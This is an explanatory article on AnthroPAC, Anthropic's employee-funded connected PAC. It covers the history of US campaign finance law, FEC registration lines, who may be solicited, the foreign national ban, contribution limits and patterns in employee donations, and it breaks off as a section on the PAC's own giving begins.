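# AnthroPAC's Legal Form: An Employee-Funded Connected PAC, Not a Super PAC

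## Company money, political committees and US election law

AnthroPAC is a political action committee (PAC), a registered group that raises money and spends it on US federal elections. Its purpose is to give voluntary donations from Anthropic's employees to candidates for Congress. Some news outlets, including the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, incorrectly called it a super PAC, which may take unlimited money but may not give any of it to candidates.

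Anthropic, the American AI company that makes the Claude models, registered AnthroPAC on April 3, 2026. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026), federal law caps each employee's gift at $5,000 a year, and the money will go to candidates of both parties. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties* states that AnthroPAC is not a super PAC and compares it to the corporate PACs of Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

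The legal term for this kind of committee is a "separate segregated fund", because its money is kept in a bank account apart from the sponsor's. Most people call it a corporate PAC or connected PAC. The sponsor, here Anthropic, is the "connected organization".

### Giving to a candidate and spending on one's own

Federal law distinguishes contributions from independent expenditures. A contribution is money or anything else of value given to a candidate, party or political committee, including free office space or the loan of staff. An independent expenditure is money that someone spends on their own message openly urging people to vote for or against a candidate, without coordinating with any candidate or party.

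A donor's check to a House candidate's campaign is a contribution, while a billboard the donor buys to support the candidate without consulting the campaign is an independent expenditure. If the campaign helped choose the slogan, the billboard could become an "in-kind" contribution under the Code of Federal Regulations and be subject to the rules on contributions.

Most of the differences between AnthroPAC and a super PAC follow from a distinction the Supreme Court drew in 1976 between gifts to candidates and independent spending. After the Watergate scandal, Congress passed a 1974 law that limited an individual's gifts to $1,000 per candidate per election and independent spending for a candidate to $1,000 a year. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court struck down the cap on independent spending but left limits on gifts in place, as the political scientist Anthony Corrado recounts in *Money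 and Politics*. The justices reasoned that a large gift can buy a favor from the politician who receives it, whereas a cap on a person's own spending directly restricts speech.

### The ban on company money

Before 1907, American companies could give freely to federal campaigns. Some reportedly gave $50,000 or more to the national parties, and in 1896 and 1900 Mark Hanna raised millions for William McKinley's presidential campaigns, mostly from businesses and from rich people with an interest in government policy. In 1904 the Democratic nominee, Alton Parker, accused companies of using campaign gifts to buy influence with President Theodore Roosevelt, which Roosevelt denied. After the election, Corrado writes, several large companies admitted to investigators that they had given large sums to the Republican campaign, and Roosevelt asked Congress for reform in two annual messages.

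Congress responded with the Tillman Act of January 1907, which barred corporations from making a "money contribution" in connection with a federal election. A company that broke the law faced a fine of up to $5,000, and a director or officer who consented to the contribution faced up to a year in prison.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Congress of Industrial Organizations* (1948), Justice Stanley Reed wrote that the lawmakers of 1907 wanted to destroy the influence companies had gained over elections through their contributions. He wrote that they also felt executives had no moral right to give stockholders' money to political parties without the stockholders' consent. A fund of voluntary donations addresses the concern about consent well, because everyone who contributes has agreed to. It does much less about influence, since the fund still carries the company's name.

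In *Revisiting the Fable of Reform*, the legal scholar Allison Hayward (2008) rejects the account of this history that Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote into a 1957 opinion, in which Congress regulated by measured steps as each need arose. Later judges relied on that account when they deferred to Congress and upheld new limits. Hayward argues that politicians at each step exploited public feeling to cut off their rivals' money. What Congress did next to the unions fits her argument rather well.

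### The unions' answer

Under Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal, labor unions became an important source of money for the Democratic Party. Republicans and Southern Democrats wanted to reduce the unions' influence, and in 1943 they passed the War Labor Disputes Act over Roosevelt's veto. The act included a ban on gifts from union treasuries to federal candidates. The ban lapsed after the war, but Republicans won Congress in 1946 and made it permanent in the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947.

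In 1947 Congress also widened the ban to cover any "contribution or expenditure". The old law covered only a "contribution". Congressional committees investigating the 1944 and 1946 campaigns had taken that to mean a direct gift or payment, so a union or company could easily get around the ban by helping a candidate indirectly.

Unions kept giving despite the 1943 ban. The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of unions, collected voluntary gifts from members through its Political Action Committee, the source of the name "PAC". According to the Center for Public Integrity, the ban did not cover this money because it did not come from dues. Senator Robert Taft, the chief sponsor of the 1947 law, accepted the same reasoning on the Senate floor, saying that unions could use money for elections if people had given it voluntarily for that purpose.

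Prosecutors charged the CIO under the ban over an issue of its weekly newspaper that endorsed a congressional candidate in Maryland. In 1948, the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant to outlaw a union's regular paper. Prosecutors also charged the United Auto Workers for using treasury money to sponsor television broadcasts that promoted congressional candidates in 1954. The Court let that prosecution go ahead in 1957, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Auto Workers (1957)*, but a jury then acquitted the union.

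Neither case settled how voluntary a voluntary fund had to be, or how independent of the union. The Supreme Court took up those questions in a case involving Pipefitters Local 562. From 1949 to 1962, the local required its members and others working under its jurisdiction to pay into a political fund. It then replaced this with a nominally voluntary fund, but union agents still collected the money at job sites, on union time, at a set rate based on hours worked, and union officers kept unlimited control of it. Some workers believed they had to pay. A jury convicted the union and three of its officers.

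In *Pipefitters v. United States* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the convictions. The majority held that a political fund had to be "separate" from the union only in the sense that its money was kept strictly apart from dues and assessments. Union officials could ask for donations themselves if they made clear that the money was for politics and that anyone could refuse without reprisal. The trial judge had wrongly let the jury convict without finding that the payments were effectively dues.

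This is why a connected PAC can be "separate" from its sponsor and still under the sponsor's control. The separation is between bank accounts.

### Sun Oil's question

Congress had already written the practice into law when the justices ruled. The Federal Election Campaign Act of 1971 took effect in April 1972, between the argument in *Pipefitters* and the decision. An amendment by Representative Orval Hansen allowed companies and unions to spend their own money on three political purposes: communicating with their stockholders or members on any subject, running nonpartisan drives to get those same people to register and vote, and setting up, administering and raising money for a "separate segregated fund". Unions had supported the amendment and companies had opposed it.

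Companies were slow to use Hansen's third exception, partly because nobody knew for certain whom they could ask for money. Unlike the first two exceptions, which mentioned stockholders and members, it mentioned no one. In 1975 Sun Oil asked the Federal Election Commission (FEC) about this. Congress had created the FEC the year before to enforce campaign finance law. The company wanted to spend its own money on running a committee called SunPAC and on a payroll plan that would hold each employee's political donations in a separate account.

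FEC staff relied on *Pipefitters* in the first draft of their answer, dated October 9, 1975, to conclude that Sun Oil could direct how SunPAC spent its money. But the draft would have let the company pay only for fundraising appeals to stockholders. A copy reached the White House, where Dick Cheney (1975), then an aide to President Gerald Ford, forwarded it with a note saying that it "could have a major impact" and that the lawyers should look at it.

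The FEC's final opinion, *AO 1975-23* (1975), came out on November 24 and was much broader, allowing Sun Oil to ask all of its employees, as well as its stockholders, for PAC contributions.

Commissioners Harris and Tiernan dissented. They wrote that Hansen's third exception, taken literally, would let a company appeal to the entire public, and that a full-page newspaper advertisement asking for donations would then be campaign advertising at the company's expense. Nobody had argued for that, so the exception needed a limit. The two commissioners took one from the neighboring exceptions, which covered stockholders for a company and members for a union. They found nothing in the wording that separated employees from the general public, and that point is hard to answer.

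The dissenters also compared how many people each side could solicit. The majority had allowed Sun Oil to solicit both its 126,555 stockholders and its 27,707 employees, while a union could solicit only the employees who were its members. Nationally, companies could already reach more than 30 million stockholders, while unions could reach 18 million members. The ruling potentially gave companies access to almost the entire national workforce as well.

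### The limits of 1976

Congress cut the ruling back within six months. The D.C. Circuit described the negotiations in *International Association of Machinists and Aerospace Workers v. Federal Election Commission* (1982), a later challenge to the result. The House wanted to let companies ask only stockholders and "executive officers" for contributions, but Congress adopted the Senate's broader phrase, "executive or administrative personnel". Senator Bob Packwood proposed two amendments that would have gone further. The first, which would have let companies and unions ask everyone in the firm, failed by 45 votes to 40. The second would have extended solicitation only to employees who were neither supervisors nor union members, who by his count made up half the workforce of the major corporations. Other senators worried about coercion, and the amendment failed by 47 votes to 33.

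A company may therefore freely ask its stockholders, its executive and administrative staff, and the families of both. Congress defined administrative staff broadly, as salaried people with policymaking, managerial, professional or supervisory responsibilities, and the negotiators' report gave lawyers and engineers as examples. The company may appeal to other employees at most twice a year, by letter to their homes, under a system that keeps it from learning who gave $50 or less. The FEC applied the new limits from May 11, 1976.

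Connected PACs spread quickly among companies. In 1975 there were 139 corporate PACs, which raised $5.8 million, and 226 union PACs, which raised $18.5 million. By 1980 there were 1,204 corporate PACs, which had $34 million, and 297 union PACs, which raised $26 million. The machinists' union and its fellow plaintiffs presented these figures to the D.C. Circuit and blamed the 1976 amendments for the change. They estimated that executive and administrative staff supplied 90 percent of the corporate money. They argued that the law now favored companies over unions, that an employer's request for political money is inherently coercive, and that stockholders who disagreed with a PAC's politics should not have to pay its running costs.

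The court rejected all three claims. The plaintiffs had cited how often and how much managers gave as evidence of coercion. The court answered that managers could give just as often and as much because they see the company's interests as their own and can afford to. The law calls a gift "voluntary" if nobody threatened the donor or made the gift a condition of the job, so the term does not indicate why the donor gave.

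### The rule, and the forms that sit beside it

The resulting rule, still in force, bars a company from giving its own money to federal candidates but lets it run a fund that gives them money contributed by other people.

The U.S. Code's *Contributions or expenditures by national banks, corporations, or labor organizations* (52 U.S.C. 30118) applies its ban to "any corporation whatever", but its definition of the banned payments excludes the cost of setting up a separate segregated fund, administering it and asking for donations to it. Anthropic may therefore pay AnthroPAC's lawyers and accountants from company funds. It may also control the committee, as the FEC's *Understanding the SSF and its connected organization* confirms. It may not add company money to the fund used for contributions to candidates.

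The statute's text still bans company expenditures too, but court rulings in 2010 allowed companies to spend independently of candidates. In February 2026 Anthropic pledged $20 million of its own money, separately from AnthroPAC, to Public First, an advocacy group that backs candidates who favor AI safety rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

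The FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* first sorts PACs by whether they have a company, union or association behind them. Its *Types of nonconnected PACs* then sorts them by what they do with the money, and treats super PACs and hybrid PACs as special cases of nonconnected PACs. A 501(c)(4) group, named after a section of the tax code, is not a PAC, but it has its own disclosure duties when it makes independent expenditures (Congressional Research Service, 2018).

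| Form | Definition |
|---|---|
| Connected PAC | A PAC that a company, union or association sets up and runs on voluntary gifts from people tied to it; it may give to candidates. |
| Nonconnected PAC | A PAC with no company or union sponsor, which may ask the general public for money; the traditional kind may give to candidates. |
| Super PAC | A PAC that makes only independent expenditures, may take unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, and may not give to candidates. |
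| Hybrid PAC | A PAC with two bank accounts, one limited and able to give to candidates, one unlimited and only for independent spending. |
| 501(c)(4) group | A tax-exempt "social welfare" nonprofit that may do some political work and generally need not name its donors. |

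## What Anthropic registered in April 2026

To operate as a federal PAC, a group must first file a statement of organization, known as Form 1, with the FEC. The four-page form identifies the committee, its type, any sponsor, the people who keep its records and its bank, but lists no dollar amounts.

In an April 3 filing, Anthropic registered the Anthropic PBC Political Action Committee (AnthroPAC) under FEC identification number C00946111. "PBC" stands for public benefit corporation, a company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. AnthroPAC is the company's first employee-funded PAC, according to The Hill's *Anthropic launches new corporate PAC to ramp up election spending* (2026).

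### The lines of the form

The FEC's *Registering an SSF* explains how a connected PAC, which the agency calls a separate segregated fund (SSF), should fill in each line of the registration form. Its invented example, Critical Reason PAC, has E. Manuel Kant as treasurer and John Locke as keeper of its records.

The first page lists the committee's name, contact details and founding date. A connected PAC must file within 10 days of being founded, so if Anthropic met the deadline, it founded AnthroPAC no earlier than March 24.

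The committee's legal type goes on line 5. Box 5(e) is for a separate segregated fund, and beside it the committee marks whether its sponsor is a corporation with or without capital stock, a union, a membership organization, a trade association or a cooperative. A company's PAC, such as AnthroPAC, belongs in 5(e) under "corporation". Some outlets called AnthroPAC a super PAC, but super PACs use box 5(g). Nonconnected PACs that support several candidates use 5(f), and hybrid PACs use 5(h).

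Box 5(e) also has a place to mark a "Lobbyist/Registrant PAC", a PAC set up or controlled by a registered lobbyist or an organization registered to lobby. AnthroPAC fits that description because Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect on March 19, 2024.

Line 6 is for the connected organization, which for AnthroPAC is Anthropic PBC. A connected PAC also lists any affiliated committees there. For example, if a parent company and its subsidiaries each had a PAC, the parent's PAC would have to list the others.

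The remaining lines cover the custodian of records, the treasurer and the bank. Allison Rossi signed Anthropic's form, according to the Washington Examiner, which calls Rossi "the treasurer of Anthropic". The signature line is for the committee's treasurer, a separate post, though one person can hold both. The FEC also urges committees to name an assistant treasurer, because only the treasurer or assistant treasurer may sign reports. The committee must tell the FEC about changes to any of these details within 10 days.

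### What "connected" means

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Connected organization*, the term covers an organization that "directly or indirectly establishes, administers, or financially supports" a political committee and is not a political committee itself. Any one of the three is enough. Anthropic established AnthroPAC, so it would be the connected organization even if it never spent another dollar on the PAC. A PAC does not become legally connected to a company because the company's staff fund it or because it supports politicians the company likes.

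"Financially supports" here includes paying to set up the committee, run it and raise money for it, but the Code of Federal Regulations excludes contributions to it. A company can therefore give $1 million to a super PAC without becoming its connected organization, as long as it does not also help set up or run the super PAC or pay its overhead.

The definition has an exception for members of trade associations. If Anthropic joined an association that had its own PAC, the association, not Anthropic, would be the connected organization, even if Anthropic's dues helped pay the PAC's running costs.

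According to the FEC, a limited liability company (LLC) can sponsor a connected PAC if it has chosen to be taxed as a corporation. An LLC that has chosen to be taxed as a partnership cannot, but it generally doesn't need to because, unlike a corporation, it may contribute to candidates itself.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Separate segregated funds* allows a sponsor broad control over its PAC, so Anthropic may choose and replace AnthroPAC's officers and decide which candidates get money. Companies often write bylaws for their PACs, but they don't have to, and they must file them with the FEC only if the agency asks. The Hill reported that a bipartisan board would oversee AnthroPAC, an arrangement that is likewise Anthropic's own choice.

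### Who pays the overhead

The FEC's *Day-to-day operations* lists office space, phones, salaries, utilities, supplies, bank charges and fundraising among the costs a sponsor may cover. The sponsor can spend any amount on these, and neither the company nor the PAC has to report the payments to the FEC. Anthropic could therefore spend more on running AnthroPAC than AnthroPAC gives to candidates without this appearing in public filings.

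The company can pay the PAC's bills directly or put money into a special administrative account, which must be kept separate from employees' contributions. The PAC may also pay a bill from its own funds, but it must report the expense, and the company then has 30 days to reimburse the PAC.

AnthroPAC's own figures suggest that Anthropic is paying nearly all of the PAC's overhead. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* (2026), a page on the AI news outlet's election tracker, lists $198,250 in contributions to candidates as of December 1, 2026, and transfers to party committees and other PACs that add up to $123,500. The total, $321,750, is $81 more than the $321,669 AnthroPAC had spent on everything as of October 14. If some of those contributions were made after October 14, part of the earlier spending went to other expenses. Still, the near match is roughly what one would expect if Anthropic were covering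 the lawyers and accountants.

A company may pay its PAC's overhead, but the regulation forbids it from reimbursing donors through a bonus, an expense account or some other form of compensation. If an employee gave AnthroPAC $5,000 and Anthropic then paid that employee a $5,000 bonus to make up for it, the money would really be Anthropic's, and the company would get around the ban on company contributions.

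Fundraising events are harder to classify because guests who buy tickets get a party as well as a chance to support the PAC. The regulation allows parties, dances and raffles, provided that any raffle prize is not "disproportionately valuable" and state law permits the raffle. It also suggests that the PAC repay the company for any costs above a third of the money raised. If a party cost $5,000 and raised $9,000, the PAC would repay the $2,000 above the $3,000 threshold.

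### How a nonconnected PAC differs

A nonconnected PAC has no company or union to pay its bills, so it normally pays them from the contributions it raises. According to an older FEC brochure, a nonconnected PAC must report all its operating and fundraising expenses, while a connected PAC reports only those it pays itself.

When a sponsor pays a connected PAC's operating costs, the PAC can give much more to candidates. Suppose a connected PAC and a nonconnected PAC each collect $400,000 and each need $100,000 for staff, lawyers and accountants. The nonconnected PAC has $300,000 left to give, while the connected PAC can give the full $400,000 if its sponsor covers the $100,000.

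Some nonconnected PACs have a kind of sponsor, such as a partnership or an unincorporated association. The FEC's *Understanding nonconnected PACs* explains that any support from such a sponsor counts as a contribution and falls under the usual annual limits. A corporation can't provide this support, because the only political committees it may contribute to are super PACs and, through their unlimited accounts, hybrid PACs, according to the FEC's *Making disbursements as an SSF or connected organization*. If Anthropic wants to pay the running costs of a PAC that gives to candidates, it has to use a connected PAC.

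The main advantage of a nonconnected PAC is that it can ask the general public for money. A connected PAC can ask only people with ties to its sponsor, which is a serious restriction for a small company but less so for one with many well-paid employees.

### The sponsor's name

The U.S. Code requires the name of a separate segregated fund, or connected PAC, to include the name of its connected organization. Congress wanted the public to be able to see which sponsor the PAC belongs to.

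The Code of Federal Regulations' *Names of political committees* requires a fund's name to include its sponsor's full name. According to the FEC's *Naming the SSF*, that includes endings such as "Inc." or "Corp.", so Acme Industries Corp. could name its fund "Acme Industries Corp. PAC". This is why AnthroPAC's official name has "PBC" in the middle.

A fund may also use a shorter name on its checks and letterhead and when making contributions, but that name must contain an abbreviation or acronym that people clearly recognize as the sponsor's. The fund must give both names on its statement of organization, in its reports to the FEC, and in the "paid for by" notices on its public political advertisements.

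The FEC has ruled on which abbreviations are clear enough. In 1980 it rejected "Mid-Am PAC" for the fund of Mid-American Dairymen, Inc., because the name did not recognizably identify the sponsor. In 2000 it accepted "SAPPI PAC" for the fund of SAPPI Fine Paper North America/S.D. Warren Company, because well-known financial reference works used "SAPPI" for the company.

"AnthroPAC" falls between the two. Like "Mid-Am", it shortens the company's name, and people don't usually call Anthropic "Anthro". But "Anthropic" is a distinctive name, unlike "Mid-American", which many organizations could use. A strict reading of the 1980 decision would count against the short name but would not affect the committee's status as a connected PAC or its official name.

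### A committee with one more letter

On April 6, three days after Anthropic's filing, a private individual registered a committee called AnthropPAC, with an extra "p". Its FEC number is C00946376. Someone searching FEC records by name could easily open the wrong file.

AnthropPAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026) lists April 1 as its founding date, two days before Anthropic filed. One person is the committee's founder, treasurer, keeper of records and designated agent. The filing ends with the message "Please don't make the machines that kill us all".

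The two committees differ most clearly on line 6, where AnthroPAC lists Anthropic PBC as its connected organization and AnthropPAC lists "NONE". A separate segregated fund always has a sponsor, so a committee without one must be some other type and cannot properly check box 5(e). A connected PAC must also include its sponsor's full name on line 1, and "AnthropPAC" does not contain "Anthropic PBC" or even the whole word "Anthropic".

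The source of a PAC's donations does not determine whether it is a connected PAC. Transformer lists Anthropic as the employer of all 20 of AnthroPAC's top donors, as one would expect of a company PAC. But Anthropic's employees can also give to AnthropPAC, which would still be a nonconnected committee even if hundreds of them did, because Anthropic did not set it up, does not run it and does not pay its overhead.

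The federal naming rule does little to stop a stranger from registering a name close to a company's. With a few exceptions, it bars a committee from using a candidate's name without the candidate's authorization, but it gives companies no similar protection. It requires a company's own PAC to carry the company's name but doesn't stop other committees from choosing a similar one. The identification number and line 6 are therefore much safer guides than the name.

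### Other technology companies

AnthroPAC is a standard corporate tool. Anthropic adopted it fairly late compared with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which are all much older companies.

Neither the Washington Examiner nor The Hill names OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, among the technology companies with a connected PAC, although both outlets were only giving examples. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman has given money to Leading the Future, a super PAC that said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. His donations do not make OpenAI that super PAC's connected organization or give OpenAI a connected PAC of its own.

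## Who may pay into AnthroPAC, and how much

Federal law restricts whom AnthroPAC may ask for money much more tightly than whose money it may accept. Under the rules for company PACs in *Corporate and Labor Organization Activity*, part of the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), AnthroPAC may accept a contribution from anyone who can lawfully make one. But the 1976 limits let it freely ask only Anthropic's "restricted class" of stockholders, executive and administrative staff, and relatives who live with them.

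Someone in Ohio with no connection to Anthropic could therefore mail AnthroPAC a $100 check, and AnthroPAC could keep it. But AnthroPAC could not tell the public that it accepts such checks, because the FEC's training materials *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 1* (2025) count publicizing that right as a solicitation.

Praising a PAC can also count as a solicitation. In a 1979 example from the training materials, a company message counted as one although it never asked for money. The message welcomed employees' interest in politics and called RAYPAC, the firm's PAC, a way to make business people's voice heard. By contrast, Union Carbide could tell its shareholders in 1982 that it supported its PAC's operation and give an address for more information. Anthropic may likewise publish how much AnthroPAC has raised and which candidates it supports, but a public blog post urging people to support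 AnthroPAC would break the rule.

Accidentally sending an appeal to the wrong person is not a violation under the regulation, as long as Anthropic had made its best efforts to follow the rules and fixes the problem once it finds out.

### Which employees count as executive or administrative staff

Under the 1976 definition, an employee must earn a salary and have certain kinds of responsibilities. Professional work meets the second requirement, and engineers count as professionals, so a salaried software engineer at Anthropic almost certainly qualifies without managing anyone.

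The most common job title among AnthroPAC's donors is "Member of Technical Staff", according to Transformer's *Anthropic*, a page that tracks political donations by the company and its employees. But the test depends on a person's actual duties, not their title. Under the regulation, the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal minimum wage and overtime law, can serve as a guide in close cases, such as a researcher who is not an engineer.

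Companies often skip the second test and treat all salaried employees as eligible. The law firm Covington warns in *Communicating with the Restricted Class* (2016) that this may be hard to defend for lower-level employees. The Public Affairs Council's *Slides from the Summit* (2026) uses exemption from the overtime law as a rough guide, but excludes exempt employees who are paid hourly or are in unions, most first-line supervisors of hourly staff, and possibly outside salespeople.

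Some of AnthroPAC's donors have jobs that place them less clearly in the restricted class than an engineer's would. They include account executives, recruiters, accounting staff and an "administrative business partner". People who work on commission can qualify if they have the required responsibilities and the company withholds income tax from their pay. Outside consultants who are not employees do not qualify. These job titles are not evidence that Anthropic asked anyone outside the restricted class to give, because some of these donors may manage others or own stock, and employees outside the class may still give without being asked.

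### When shares make an employee a stockholder

Anthropic may also ask any individual stockholder to contribute, whatever that person's job. To count as a stockholder, a person must have a vested interest in the stock, the power to direct any votes it carries, and the right to receive dividends.

The FEC applied this test to employees of the oil company Ashland in *Advisory Opinion 1998-12* (1998). Ashland's PAC wanted to solicit people who held company stock through a savings plan, many of whom were not executives. Their shares were fully vested, and they could tell the plan's trustee how to vote those shares. But the plan automatically reinvested their dividends in Ashland stock, so it was less clear that they had a right to receive dividends.

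The FEC answered that an employee qualified if they could withdraw at least one share without a penalty, such as suspension from the plan. An employee who had already withdrawn a share and still held one also qualified. Employees did not qualify if their only shares were in an account that held part of Ashland's matching contributions and that they generally could not withdraw from until they left the company.

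At Anthropic, an employee who owns vested shares outright would normally pass the test. An employee who holds only unexercised stock options would fail, however valuable the options were. An option is a right to buy a share later, usually at a fixed price, and its holder has no share to vote and no right to dividends until then. An employee who holds only unvested shares would also fail.

Owning stock makes little difference for Anthropic's engineers, whom the company may solicit anyway. It matters more for hourly staff and former employees. According to the FEC's *Solicitable class of corporation*, a company may not solicit former employees unless they are stockholders or family members of stockholders. A former Anthropic employee who kept one qualifying share would still be in the restricted class.

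The group of people AnthroPAC may ask for money could soon become much larger. Anthropic (2026) announced on October 26 that it had filed to sell Class A common stock to the public and list it on Nasdaq. Once that happens, AnthroPAC could solicit any American who owns a qualifying share, even one who has never worked at Anthropic. At Sun Oil in 1975, stockholders outnumbered employees by more than four to one.

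### Letters to everyone else

Anthropic may also ask the families of its remaining employees for money in its twice-yearly letters. Before sending the letters, the company or its PAC must appoint a custodian, such as a bank, to receive the money and keep small donors anonymous, according to the FEC's *Twice-yearly solicitations of expanded class*. The custodian generally may not be a stockholder or employee of the company, though the PAC's treasurer may serve if they keep donors' names secret and stay out of decisions about whom to support.

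Employees reply to the custodian, who puts the money in a separate account and tells the PAC the names of people who gave more than $50 at once or more than $200 over the year. For everyone else, the PAC learns only the total number of contributions, so the company cannot tell whether a particular employee gave $25 or nothing.

Companies may not collect this money through payroll deduction. The method also involves two letters a year and an outside custodian, so it is a lot of trouble for sums that are likely to be small. A company with many salaried professionals has little reason to use it.

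### Foreign nationals

Anthropic competes for researchers from around the world, so the ban on foreign contributions probably matters more to AnthroPAC than to the average corporate PAC. According to the FEC's *Foreign nationals*, the ban applies to anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident (green card holder). The ban covers federal, state and local elections.

Covington's *Compliance with Ban on Contributions from Foreign Nationals* (2016) explains that a work visa, even a long-term one, doesn't make someone eligible to contribute. An Anthropic engineer on a work visa therefore can't give AnthroPAC anything, even if an eligible colleague with the same job, salary and stock could give $5,000. The visa holder's American spouse could give, but only from the spouse's own money, because the law also bans indirect contributions by foreign nationals.

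The law bans knowingly asking foreign nationals for money as well as taking it. Covington points out that this can complicate a routine appeal at a meeting of senior executives if some of them are foreign nationals. As of 2016, the FEC had given no guidance on whether a disclaimer would solve the problem.

A PAC can break the rule without being certain that a donor is foreign. It does so if it knows facts that would make a reasonable person ask, such as a foreign address or bank account, and doesn't ask. The FEC has said that a surname alone is no reason to inquire. But Anthropic would find it hard to claim ignorance about its own staff, since US employers have to check that the people they hire are allowed to work in the country.

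Foreign nationals also may not take part in decisions about AnthroPAC's contributions or administration. Without that rule, someone barred from contributing could direct hundreds of thousands of dollars of their colleagues' money. A foreign national may not sit on the board that oversees AnthroPAC, and a foreign executive may not tell the board which candidates to support. The rule does not apply to green card holders.

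According to LexBlog, the FEC has consistently found violations of this part of the ban when foreign nationals helped manage a corporate PAC or choose whom it supported. But the agency has allowed some minor work, such as research and translation by a foreign intern at a political party.

### What makes a gift voluntary

The law's ban on coercion covers physical force, job discrimination and financial reprisals. A connected PAC also may not use fees that people must pay to keep their jobs, even if the company promises to refund anyone who asks.

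Anyone who asks an employee for a contribution, whether in conversation or by email, must explain the PAC's political purpose and the employee's right to refuse without reprisal. The FEC's *Notices required on SSF solicitations* adds that calling the contribution "voluntary" is not enough.

Anthropic may suggest an amount, such as 1 percent of salary, but may not set a minimum. If it suggests an amount, it must say that this is only a suggestion, that the employee may give more or less, and that the company will not favor or disadvantage anyone because of what they give. The FEC does let PACs offer premiums to people who give a specified amount, so a $500 donor could get a small gift that a $50 donor does not.

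The company may not pay employees back for their contributions, but it may make a donation to charity in return. *FEC Approves Two-to-One Charitable Matching Program*, by Wiley Rein, a law firm that helps companies set up PAC fundraising, describes one such program. The FEC concluded that making a charitable donation less of a burden for the donor was not indirect compensation, and it allowed the match as a fundraising expense. This is a generous reading, because an employee who would have given to the charity anyway can let the company do it and save the money.

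Many companies collect PAC contributions from employees' paychecks. Employees must authorize the deductions first and may stop them at any time. A company may not deduct money automatically and leave employees to ask for it back. In the FEC's *SSF: Payroll deduction example*, an employee of a fictional company chooses an amount per pay period, confirms that the contribution is voluntary and acknowledges the $5,000 annual limit.

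Errors in payroll deduction paperwork can lead to large fines. A labor union and its PAC had written authorizations for only 125 of the 1,310 members who gave through payroll deduction, according to *PAC Payroll Deduction and Disclaimer Errors Result in $92,650 Civil Penalty*. Even those 125 forms did not state that giving was voluntary or that members could refuse.

These rules govern what a company says and does. They can't remove the pressure an employee may feel when a manager does the asking.

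### The $5,000 cap

Federal law limits each person's contributions to AnthroPAC to $5,000 a year, so Anthropic cannot raise the limit. The same limit applies to contributions to any other PAC that gives to candidates, whether or not a company sponsors it.

The limit resets each January 1, so an employee could give $5,000 on December 31, 2026, and another $5,000 the next day. But because Anthropic registered AnthroPAC in April 2026, nobody could give it more than $5,000 before the November elections. The limit applies to each person, so a married couple could together give $10,000 a year.

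An employee may give AnthroPAC at most $5,000 a year in total, and the people who run AnthroPAC decide how to divide the money among candidates. Bloomberg Government reported the limit correctly on the day Anthropic registered AnthroPAC. The Washington Examiner wrongly wrote that employees could give up to $5,000 "per candidate for the 2026 election cycle", which would let an employee give $50,000 to support ten candidates.

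The Examiner may have confused this limit with another $5,000 limit. A PAC that is old and large enough to qualify as a "multicandidate committee" may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. The FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) lists both limits.

| Who gives | Who receives | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | AnthroPAC, or another PAC that gives to candidates | $5,000 | Calendar year |
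| One person | A federal candidate | $3,500 | Each election |
| One person | A national party committee | $44,300 | Calendar year |
| One person | A super PAC | None | None |
| A multicandidate PAC | A federal candidate | $5,000 | Each election |

Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025) explains that one person may give a candidate up to $7,000 over a primary and a general election, because the two count separately. The FEC adjusts the limit on individuals' gifts to candidates for inflation every two years, but not the $5,000 limit on gifts to PACs, so inflation slowly reduces the value of a maximum gift to AnthroPAC.

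Giving to AnthroPAC does not reduce how much a person may give to candidates. An employee who has given AnthroPAC the full $5,000 may still give $7,000 directly to each of several candidates. By mid-October 2026, Transformer listed $657,062 from Anthropic's employees to just three campaigns, those of Alex Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, and $360,074 to AnthroPAC.

### How employees have paid

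That $360,074 came in 384 contributions. Fifty-one people, including the Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark and Samuel McCandlish, had each given exactly $5,000, all but one in a single payment. Together they gave $255,000, or about 71 percent of the money.

The next most common large total was $2,080, in five payments. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder, was one of 24 people listed with that amount. Two more people reach it if their payments under two different job titles are combined.

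Five equal payments totaling $2,080 would be $416 each, and twelve payments of $416 make $4,992, just under the cap. This could be a monthly plan that charges each donor's credit card $416. But five other people had each given $1,872 in five payments, which is nine times $208. That total would make sense if they were giving $208 twice a month and missed one of the ten dates, perhaps because they signed up late.

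Twice-monthly payroll has 24 paydays a year, so $208 is the highest whole-dollar deduction an employee could keep up all year without exceeding the $5,000 limit. It adds up to $4,992, while $209 would add up to $5,016. Some donors' totals instead fit a deduction of $208.33, which is $5,000 divided by 24. For example, one person had given $1,458 in four payments, which is about seven times $208.33.

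These are almost certainly payroll deductions, with AnthroPAC's reports combining each month's two paydays. If so, Anthropic must have considered these donors part of its restricted class, because it may not use payroll deduction for anyone else.

The five payments would fit the months from May to September. An employee who started in May and continued through December would give $3,328 in 2026 and could add $1,672 before reaching the cap. A full year of deductions in 2027 would total $4,992.

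If the 51 people who gave $5,000 did so again in 2027, and the 26 who had given $2,080 kept giving at the same rate all year, AnthroPAC would get $384,792 from these 77 people. To raise $1 million in a year, it would need 200 people to give the full $5,000.

AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 by October 14, 2026, according to Transformer, or about 81 full contributions' worth. Some of the difference between this total and the $360,074 from listed employees probably came from people who gave $200 or less, since the FEC's public lists generally omit them.

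The cap makes the number of donors matter much more than their wealth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the advocacy group Public First in a single contribution, but he could give AnthroPAC no more than a recruiter or an accountant at the company could.

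## What AnthroPAC may give, and what it gave

Federal law also limits how much AnthroPAC may give to any one candidate, party or PAC. The limits change once a PAC becomes a multicandidate committee, and the FEC lists both sets for 2025–26.

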